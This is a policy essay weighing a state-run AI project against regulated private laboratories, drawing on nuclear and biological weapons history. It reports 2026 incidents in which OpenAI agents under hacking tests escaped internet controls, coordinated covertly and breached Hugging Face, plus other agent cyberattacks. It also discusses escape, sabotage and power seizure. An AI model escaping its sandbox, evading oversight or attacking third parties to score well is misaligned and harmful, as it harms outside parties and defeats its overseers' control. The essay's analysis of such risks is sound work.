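As far as anyone knows, no thief has stolen an American nuclear weapon and no officer has fired one without authority. But the same establishment scattered plutonium at Palomares, polluted Hanford and sent bomber crews to their aircraft because of a faulty computer chip. This record might suggest that security agencies handle thieves and traitors well but the dangers of their own mission badly.

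The other cases don't divide so neatly. Soviet spies copied the Manhattan Project's designs, and someone took EternalBlue from the NSA. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, a trusted scientist carried out the worst attack connected with American biodefence. The agencies were good at guarding heavy objects they could count and lock up, but much worse at guarding information and germs, because a thief can copy a file or grow a culture from a tiny sample without leaving anything missing. Naval Reactors is the exception on the other side, because its own mission created the danger of a reactor accident, and it has never had one.

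### Mistakes about rivals

Fear of a rival drove several programmes even though the evidence of a threat had weakened or had never been strong. The United States spent nearly all the Manhattan Project's money after Germany had given up on a bomb. It deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles although satellites had disproved the missile gap. In the Soviet Union, the KGB told scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons.

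But intelligence agencies did not always exaggerate rivals' programmes. The first Soviet atomic test surprised most American planners, and the CIA knew very little about Soviet biological weapons when Nixon gave up the American ones. Nixon's decision is the best evidence that uncertainty about a rival does not always speed up weapons work.

Governments that overestimated a rival built weapons that remained after the estimate was corrected, while those that underestimated one could still respond later, though sometimes from a worse position. Better intelligence would have helped in both cases, but the missile gap suggests that correcting an estimate does not by itself reverse a build-up.

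### After the first reason disappears

None of the eight programmes stopped simply because the original reason for it had disappeared. Even the American biological programme, which Nixon ended, continued for 24 years after the defeat of Germany and Japan.

*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* explains this persistence partly by the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, armies, budgets and alliances depend on it, so it is hard to give up. The public applies little pressure to change course. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war could well kill them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems. They tend to regard it as distant and beyond their control.

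Programmes can still shrink a great deal. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by 83% since 1986, mostly because the Cold War ended. South Africa, which is not in the table, built six nuclear bombs, partly because it feared Soviet-backed forces in Angola, and dismantled them all around 1990 as that threat faded. Its leaders also wanted to end the country's isolation, and may not have wanted a future black-majority government to inherit the bombs.

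Governments can give up weapons that work. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme just when it had reached fruition after 25 years. A case study summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to a mix of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. That mix may be hard to reproduce.

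### When security programmes were safer

In the safest programmes, someone who understood the technology and did not have to meet the production schedule had the power to stop work. The director of Naval Reactors had this power, as did SUBSAFE's certifiers and, at Fort Detrick, the CDC, but the bomb factories had nobody in that position.

The power to halt operations is of little use without regular reports of faults. Naval crews reported even trivial faults, whereas Dugway learned that it was shipping live anthrax only when a customer noticed. Clear rules for using the power matter too. In June 2026 the commerce secretary could force two AI models offline but had no published standard for doing so.

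The nuclear arsenal is the main exception, because it became safer even though its engineers could never take a weapon out of service. Much of the improvement came from exposing fewer weapons to danger, which does not require an independent inspector and was rarely done for safety alone.

Programmes also adopted caution more readily when it served the mission, as it did with the Navy's reactors but not with its Trident II warheads. When insiders failed to act, improvement often depended on outsiders, such as the FBI agents who raided Rocky Flats. The Soviet programmes had no equivalent outsiders, and their failures stayed hidden for longer.

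None of these conditions requires military control. Civil aviation, for example, has independent accident investigators and a steady flow of fault reports. Being part of the state gave Naval Reactors money, legal authority and a director with an eight-year term. Those advantages helped because the organisation used them for safety, whereas the bomb factories also had plenty of money but did not use it that way.

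### Sears's theory

Better management of a technology does not explain why governments chose to compete over it. The political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain that choice in his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023).

Sears describes a process that begins when a person or group with a claim to authority, such as scientists, declares that a technology threatens humanity and calls for extraordinary action. No world government exists to act on the declaration, so the response depends on the great powers. Sears defines these as the states able to destroy humanity, which he takes to be the United States, Russia and China.

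Two accounts of the danger then compete inside each government. In one, the technology threatens everyone, so rivals should restrain themselves together. In the other, a hostile state threatens the nation, so the nation needs the technology first. If the great powers broadly accept the first account, they can reach an agreement. If the second prevails, they fear one another more than the technology and the attempt to protect humanity fails, which Sears called macrosecuritisation failure.

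He proposed three variables to explain which account prevails. The first is how stable the balance of power is, since a state rising or falling quickly has more to fear from an agreement. The second is the power and interests of the people at home trying to persuade the government. The third is what political leaders believe about the threat.

Sears's main cases were the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. The atomic case fits his variables well because the United States had a monopoly that both sides expected to end, American generals opposed international control, and the leaders were unpersuaded. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* says that Truman was only half convinced and that Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

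Conditions were better for controlling biological weapons, since both superpowers could rely on nuclear arsenals and the United States saw little use for them. With AI, the balance between the United States and China is uncertain, influential Americans are calling for a race, and Trump weakened an order on testing because he feared losing the lead. Sears also examined other dangers more briefly, counting nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter among the relative successes and climate change among the failures.

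Buzan and Wæver suggested that failure is common because states can easily come to see each other as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for a threat to humanity as a whole.

### Futerman against Aschenbrenner

In 2024 Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk, used Sears's theory to attack *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's essay series that includes *The Project*. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three described a race with China and only one clearly referred to the danger advanced AI poses to humanity.

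The word counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasised, but not that he was wrong. Futerman's argument about timing is more persuasive. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get far enough ahead to have time for safety work. To win support for an expensive and secretive project, its backers would have to convince the country that national survival depends on beating China. To use the lead for safety work, they would then have to convince officials who had accepted this that slowing down was safe. Futerman cites the Manhattan Project and the missile gap as evidence that security establishments are bad at making this change.

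*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that people with direct experience of a technology will resist abstract claims about threats, so moving the work into classified programmes makes such claims easier to believe. This prediction is untested, but it matches what happened in Moscow in 1971, when few of the people who might have objected to biological weapons knew about the programme.

Aschenbrenner replies that the size of the lead matters. He argues that a country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making its systems safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would leave no time for delay. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, during which the United States built more bombs. But nobody in 1946 feared that the bombs would act on their own, so the government had less to gain from a pause than it might have with AI.

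Futerman also warns that a nuclear power might attack first if it thought a rival was about to build AI that could defeat its deterrent. He concedes that this danger might instead lead both sides to agree on limits, since neither could be sure of winning.

Events in 2026 only partly support his argument. American officials did treat AI largely as a race and paid little attention to loss of control. But they also restricted Anthropic's models and reportedly asked companies to pause work on breaking encryption. National-security thinking can therefore slow AI down, at least when officials see a specific danger to the nation. But these measures applied only to particular models and one line of research, and did not slow the general pursuit of more capable systems.

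Some of Futerman's readers asked what he would do if governments never came to see AI as a threat to humanity. He answered that this would not make a national race any safer, and that safety standards, tests and better protection against theft can come from ordinary politics without anyone declaring an emergency. His answer is reasonable for measures that are cheap or popular, but less convincing for a long international pause, which would require governments to give up something they value.

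### Do the two accounts have to conflict?

Nixon's decision is the hardest case for the theory. His advisers, and even Meselson, argued mainly from the American national interest, yet the decision made other people safer too.

Sears could reasonably reply that national interest and national securitisation are different things. Nobody important in the American government thought the country's survival depended on germ weapons, so officials could weigh costs and benefits as they would for any other policy. But this reply also gives his theory less credit for the outcome, since officials were persuaded mainly by that ordinary calculation and not by fear for humanity.

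Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, also asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union responded with the largest biological weapons programme ever. He suggests that Sears overlooked an excellent example of cooperation between great powers, the 1972 agreement to limit missile defences. That agreement also fits the theory awkwardly, because each side wanted it largely to protect its own deterrent.

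Belfield sums up Sears's view as "existential security is national security", because no nation can survive if humanity does not. Lewis-Jones concludes that governments will protect humanity only if they come to see it as part of their own security. He thinks nuclear states find this hard partly because the weapons have become part of their identity. The cases also suggest a simpler obstacle, which is that leaders had much more trouble reconciling national security with protecting humanity when they thought a technology might decide a war. The two aims were compatible when the technology offered a state little advantage or when both sides wanted the same limit.

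The definition of failure is also a problem. For Sears, an attempt fails if it does not produce "a response by states that is sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". Futerman wrote that national securitisation is therefore dangerous by definition, because it leads to failure. Commenters objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman admitted that he had worded the point badly, called the definition "quite slippery", and agreed that governments might act effectively without macrosecuritisation.

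The theory survives this objection if researchers measure separately whether the great powers accept that humanity is in danger and whether the danger then falls. The two do not always occur together. The great powers agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet programme still grew. Cooperative Threat Reduction reduced the danger, though both governments took part mainly for national reasons.

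Other explanations fit the failure of atomic control about as well. Rabitz argues that new technologies are hard to regulate because states are uncertain about them and have unequal abilities to use them. These obstacles ease with time, but by then societies have come to depend on the technology. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, blame ideas about time, finding that policymakers tend to "eternalize" threats to humanity, or treat them as permanent. If Rabitz is right, persuading leaders that humanity is in danger will not be enough, because they will still worry about who gains from an agreement. The failure of the Baruch Plan cannot show which explanation is right, because Truman and Stalin distrusted each other, had unequal power and faced a very uncertain technology at the same time.

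### Who speaks for humanity?

Hobson and Corry doubt that the habits of national security will disappear when the aim becomes protecting humanity. Those habits developed around sovereign states, and they include using emergency powers and dividing people into "us" and "them". A small security elite could end up applying them worldwide. Hobson and Corry cite Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" as a warning of where this could lead, since one remedy he considers is surveillance of the whole planet.

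The Baruch Plan shows that the worry is realistic. It offered to protect the world from atomic war, but let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage. Non-Western governments use such language too, and Vuori studies how China has used it in domestic and foreign politics.

In a 2020 message that Belfield quotes, Sears admitted that his work was "guilty of papering-over difference" and asked who defines humanity, and for what ends. He wanted a global discussion in which different communities could name the threats that mattered most to them. Such a discussion would be slow, however, and would not bind the great powers.

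Rita Floyd, a security scholar, sets stricter tests in *When is securitization morally required*. Emergency measures are permissible only if they have a reasonable chance of success, and they become a duty only after less harmful alternatives have failed. Floyd also requires the threat to be real, as Lewis-Jones explains in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*. These tests would rule out some abuses, such as emergency powers based on an invented danger. But somebody has to apply them, and in 1946 Baruch and Gromyko would each have said that his own plan passed.

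Smaller states can sometimes act without waiting for the great powers. Lewis-Jones cites Mexico, which led the negotiations for the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America. The treaty kept the weapons out of the region but did not reduce the arsenals that could destroy the rest of the world. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, questions whether survival is a self-evident goal, since nuclear states now pursue it by threatening total annihilation. Both supporters and opponents of the bomb could claim to be protecting lives.

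### How far eight cases can go

None of these patterns holds in all eight programmes, and even if one did, exceptions could still be common. By the arithmetic used earlier for the years without nuclear war, eight cases without an exception would put an upper limit of about 31% on the rate of exceptions. The programmes are also not independent, because the arsenal, the naval reactors and the bomb factories all grew out of the Manhattan Project. It would be fairer to count five cases, which raises the limit to about 45%.

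Sears's theory has a similar difficulty. If each of his three variables can be either favourable or unfavourable, they can combine in eight ways, and his three main cases cover at most three of these. His shorter studies help, but they cannot establish which variable matters most. The claim that safety needs someone with the power to stop work is better supported, because it comes largely from comparing two parts of the same nuclear establishment.

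Secrecy makes the sample smaller and less reliable. In 1985 a researcher using open sources could reasonably have called the Biological Weapons Convention a success, apart from some suspicions about Sverdlovsk. Pasechnik's defection four years later would have reversed that judgement. The NSA's files on the flaws it kept secret, or the Pentagon's findings on Minab, could change today's judgements just as much, in either direction.

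## What evidence would justify securitised AI development

Supporters of a state AI project say it would protect advanced models from theft, end the race between companies, give the country enough of a lead to take time for safety work, and give someone the authority to stop development. Each claim is plausible. But even if a state project were safer than the lightly regulated laboratories of 2026, it might be more dangerous than private laboratories under better rules.

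### The safety case for a state project

Protection from theft is the supporters' best argument. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights without government help. The podcast host Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks China may already be stealing them, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for Washington to treat the laboratories' security as a national-security responsibility rather than "a private business decision".

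Competition also discourages companies from slowing down, since customers and investors may leave for a rival that carries on. A single national project would remove domestic rivals. It could also pool the companies' computers and so lengthen the American lead over China, which Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work. The government might not have to nationalise any company. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act would let the government claim so much computing capacity that no company could train a frontier model alone, though this might fail without support from Congress or the courts.

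State control might also bring stricter standards. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, has argued that defence safety standards are stricter than the AI industry's. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, points out that the Pentagon stations inspectors inside contractors' factories while they build weapons, whereas AI developers police themselves. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon accepted "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, so it might not apply its older standards to AI.

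*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats loss of control of AI as a threat to national security alongside hostile states and terrorists, because one country's runaway AI would endanger all the others. A national-security approach can therefore be broader than the exclusive focus on rivals that critics complain about. If officials adopted this view, protecting the nation and protecting humanity would conflict less than Sears's theory suggests. So far, American officials have concentrated on hacking and China.

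### The private laboratories' record

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. The AI agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's research systems to get round the controls that kept them off the internet. They turned an internal system for distributing software into a message board and used it to coordinate without human direction. Once online, they found exposed login details for Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's AI models and datasets, and exploited them along with flaws in its systems.

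Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

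Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denied that they had "gone rogue" and said they had cheated at the task they were given. He is probably right about the motive, since the agents were pursuing a high score on a hacking test. But agents can be dangerous without rebelling, and OpenAI lost control of these for several days because it had not noticed the attack and so could not stop it.

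OpenAI had another such failure in Australia, where one of its agents got into a government health website. The Australian government called the company's disclosure of the incident inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's problems were with security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026, unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of the model's limited release. The month before, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool and information about the model.

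These incidents are strong evidence against letting the companies supervise themselves, but weaker evidence that a government laboratory would do better. The policy writer Leicht says in *Locked Down* that Anthropic's models also launched cyberattacks from inside the test environments of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body.

Private laboratories have also slowed down without being ordered to. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused some internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it met safety standards. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the test systems. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this delay would postpone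 dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Both companies chose these measures and could drop them. An accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with Trump in September relies mainly on voluntary steps such as safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether the developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. A classified project would worsen this problem unless it gave outsiders access that the companies do not.

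### Racing, sabotage and concentrated power

Futerman and Corin Katzke argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. A government would take the risk of racing only if it thought that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, would give the winner a decisive military advantage. That prospect would also give rivals a reason to attack first. Rushing would make loss of control more likely, and whoever could use a superintelligence against foreign rivals could also use it to dominate people at home.

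Hendrycks and his co-authors share the worry about attack, although they favour a national-security approach. They expect a state that bids for AI dominance to face sabotage, from covert hacking of its training runs to strikes on its data centres. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could deter everyone from trying. They cite American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme as a precedent. The deterrent might fail if a government did not notice a rival's breakthrough in time, or if sabotage led to war.

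State control would probably increase the danger of sabotage somewhat, because rivals would more easily believe that a company wants customers than that a military project has peaceful aims. Supporters of a state project can fairly reply that a private laboratory near superintelligence would also be a target, since rivals would care more about what a model could do than about who owned it, and that soldiers could protect a state site better.

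Davidson and Hadshar, who study the risks of advanced AI, compare a single Western AI project with several. They expect a single project to reduce racing between companies but are unsure how it would affect the race with China. Pooling computing power could lengthen the American lead, while bureaucracy and lost innovation could shorten it. China might respond by centralising its own work, trying harder to steal model weights or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Like Futerman, they think pausing might be harder with a single project.

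Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. When several companies are at the frontier, they have the expertise to expose a rival's model that has secret loyalties, and a commercial reason to offer their best systems to everyone. A single project could keep its best models for itself, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power permanently. Congress could write checks and balances into law, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that these would hold once the project became extremely powerful.

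This conclusion depends heavily on how likely each disaster is. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher, and expects a single project to reduce it, could reasonably accept a greater risk of a coup. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that regulation may fail to restrain the companies, that only a central project may be able to secure the weights, and that China may lack the chips to speed up.

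Leicht thinks governments will take control of frontier AI whatever anyone advises. American officials failed to restrict encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the software, but frontier AI needs huge data centres and large investments, which a government can control. That government could then use its own AI to monitor the chips and suppress competitors, so its control might last indefinitely. Leicht therefore wants to divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, the president and Congress, and government and outside bodies. Davidson and Hadshar are not convinced that centralisation is inevitable, but dividing power would be sensible either way.

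### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The comparison with the Manhattan Project, which Gibbons criticises, is misleading in several ways. The Army created a new industry, whereas a state AI project would have to absorb existing companies with customers around the world and many foreign employees. The Army also had a clear goal, a working bomb. AI development has no comparable endpoint, so a country that was ahead would have to decide repeatedly whether its lead was large enough to slow down.

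The dangers also differ. Physicists could calculate that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but no similar calculation can establish that a superintelligent model will stay under control. Unlike a bomb, an AI system can also escape on its own, as the Hugging Face agents did.

The nuclear comparison works better for materials. Hendrycks and his co-authors liken advanced chips to uranium because both are scarce physical goods that governments can track. The November framework draws on nuclear regulation rather than the race for the bomb, and proposes hazard levels for AI like those the Department of Energy uses for nuclear facilities, with stricter safeguards at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Security agencies would help set them, but companies would still build the models.

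### Regulated companies as an alternative

The fairest comparison for a state project is therefore with private laboratories that have government help against spies and a regulator that can stop them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a narrower draft, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports the advice of an expert panel in California.

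| Proposal | Power to halt a model | Other controls | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Federal regulator could block it | No binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Developer would need approval before release | Government evaluations | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal regulator could block it and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for developers | Discussion draft |
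| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department could ask a federal judge | Outside evaluators registered with the department | Private draft |
| California panel | State officials could order an emergency shutdown | Licensed auditors, possibly assigned by the state | Recommendations |

The FRONTIER Act's main idea is to license independent organisations to judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, likes the bill because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law and so can adapt as the technology changes. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the bill as introduced in July would also make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. Executive Order 14409 might never apply to those models.

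Independent auditors have conflicts of interest too. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told the California Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The California panel suggested that officials, not the companies, could choose each company's auditor. The November framework would go further and place federal examiners inside the companies, as bank regulators do at banks. That would reduce the commercial pressure, though examiners can also grow too close to the people they examine.

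Anthropic's draft sets a very high threshold for action. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No incident the laboratories have disclosed has done that much harm. Anthropic lost the use of two models in June because of a letter from the Commerce Department, so it has an obvious interest in making the department go to court. But a judge would also protect the public from a government that used safety as an excuse to punish a company.

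Any of these plans may fail in Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in January. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that tighter security for model weights and some other measures are popular enough in both parties to pass. A state project would also need money from Congress, so it is not clearly more politically feasible than these plans.

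Regulation could provide much of what supporters want from a state project. A regulator can order a halt, and a rule that binds every company removes the competitive disadvantage of slowing down alone. The NSA can help private laboratories detect intruders, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends in *After Mythos*. The case for state control depends mostly on two advantages over regulation. A state project could more easily pool the companies' computers into one larger effort, and a guarded government site might better protect model weights from a determined foreign state.

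### A break-even calculation

A simple example shows how large the advantages would have to be. The percentages below are invented, and each is the chance of one kind of catastrophe.

| Danger | Private development | State control |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, including loss of control | 5% | *a* |
| Theft or misuse | 6% | 2% |
| War | 1% | 3% |
| Total | 12% | *a* + 5% |

State control is safer only if its accident risk, *a*, plus 5% is less than 12%, so *a* must be below 7%. The state could be slightly worse than the companies at preventing accidents, but by less than two percentage points. Adding the risks is a simplification, but treating them as independent gives almost exactly the same limit.

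Changing one assumption at a time can move the limit a long way.

| Change to the invented figures | Accident risk under state control must stay below |
|---|---|
| Private theft risk is really 12%, because spies already have easy access | 13% |
| Government help cuts private theft risk to 3% | 4% |
| Rivals react strongly, raising the risk of war under state control to 6% | 4% |
| State control adds a 2% risk that a small group seizes power | 5% |
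| The last three changes together | No level is low enough |

If spies can already steal what they want from private laboratories, a state project could be a good choice even if it were fairly accident-prone. If the government can secure those laboratories instead, a state project would be justified only if it were better than the companies at preventing accidents. The record of the bomb factories suggests that it might be much worse, but the record of Naval Reactors suggests that it need not be.

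### Tests that a state project could fail

Nobody can measure these probabilities directly, but supporters of a state project could say in advance what evidence would count against it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AI development and proposes seven safety features in case it happens. The table gives a possible pass mark for each of six tests and lists the feature that comes closest.

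| Test | What would count as a pass | Who could collect the evidence | Closest feature in Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security gain | Expert attackers steal dummy weights much less often from a state site than from a private one with government help | NSA and national-laboratory teams, checked by the GAO | None, though one body would plan for theft |
| Authority to halt | A safety board stops a training run in an unannounced drill, and later a real one at a cost to the schedule | The board, reporting to Congress | Pause protocols, board with binding authority |
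| Rule for spending the lead | A written rule, fixed before the project starts, sets when to slow down and for how long | Government testers and independent evaluators | Checkpoints, limits on automated research |
| Outside review | Cleared experts whom the project did not choose see everything and publish what they can | GAO, congressional committees | Internal audit and risk monitoring |
| Rivals' reactions | Rivals do not speed up enough to cancel the gain in safety | Intelligence agencies, with a second team to challenge them | Geopolitics division, verification project |
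| Exit | The project's legal authority expires unless Congress renews it | Congress | Readiness to abandon the goal, a principle and not one of the seven |

A partial standard for judging security exists. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against 31 likely methods of attack and estimates that a laboratory could put them in place within six to 12 months. The controls are meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal employees, so adopting them would not show that a site could stop a foreign state. No public test has compared the security of a government site with that of a private laboratory. Such a test should include bribed or ideologically motivated staff, since spies inside Los Alamos did more damage than anyone who broke in.

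The June shutdown showed that the Commerce Department could take models out of use, but not that anyone would halt a government-run project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models, and to let technical staff trigger an emergency pause. Under this proposal, staff who disagreed with a decision could have someone else argue their case anonymously. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports on a House bill that would give the government emergency powers to shut down or restrict risky models at private laboratories.

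A board can respond only to incidents it knows about. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar system would have spread the news of the Hugging Face attack quickly, but only after OpenAI noticed it. Drills should therefore also measure how long the project takes to detect an agent that has escaped.

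Aschenbrenner's plan depends more on the rule for using the lead than on any other test, and no government has proposed such a rule in enough detail to check. The nearest private equivalent is a suggestion by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 30 November that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Earlier in 2026, IAPS put China seven to eight months behind the American frontier. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public American ones. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the true lead may be longer. But if it is three months, one 90-day wait would use it all up, and a rule written for an eight-month lead would probably be abandoned.

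The government's present approach does worst on outside review, because the White House keeps its testing framework secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends this, arguing that the science of testing is too young to leave much to reveal and that some secrecy helps the government prepare its cyber defences. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have long used published thresholds, such as the strength of encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The audit team that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would belong to the project, so it could find faults but would not satisfy anyone who distrusted the project's leaders. A state project that replaced Anthropic would be harder to check than the company if it offered outside reviewers less. Anthropic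 has given six METR staff employee-like access and cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

Intelligence agencies would have to judge how rivals were reacting, and they have been badly wrong before about missiles and germ weapons. They should record their forecasts before the project begins and state which developments would prove them wrong, such as China merging its AI companies or moving their researchers to secret sites. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell for a secure line to China, like the Cold War hotline, for use in a serious AI incident. The line would give each side a way to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack, though it would not reveal what a rival was building.

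The law that sets up the project needs to include a way to end it, because none of the earlier programmes simply stopped when its original reason disappeared. An expiry date would force supporters to make the case again with new evidence. But it would be a weak safeguard if Congress renewed the project routinely, or if the private laboratories had closed and left nothing to go back to. The government would therefore have to keep some private or university research going while the project ran.

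Before spending anything on a project, Congress could write the rule for the lead, the terms of outside review and the expiry date. Security teams could run the theft test at existing sites. Rivals' reactions are harder to test in advance, because rivals might not react fully until the project had started, when stopping it might no longer calm them. The government could begin with a smaller step, such as a guarded data centre that private laboratories share, and watch how China responds before going further.
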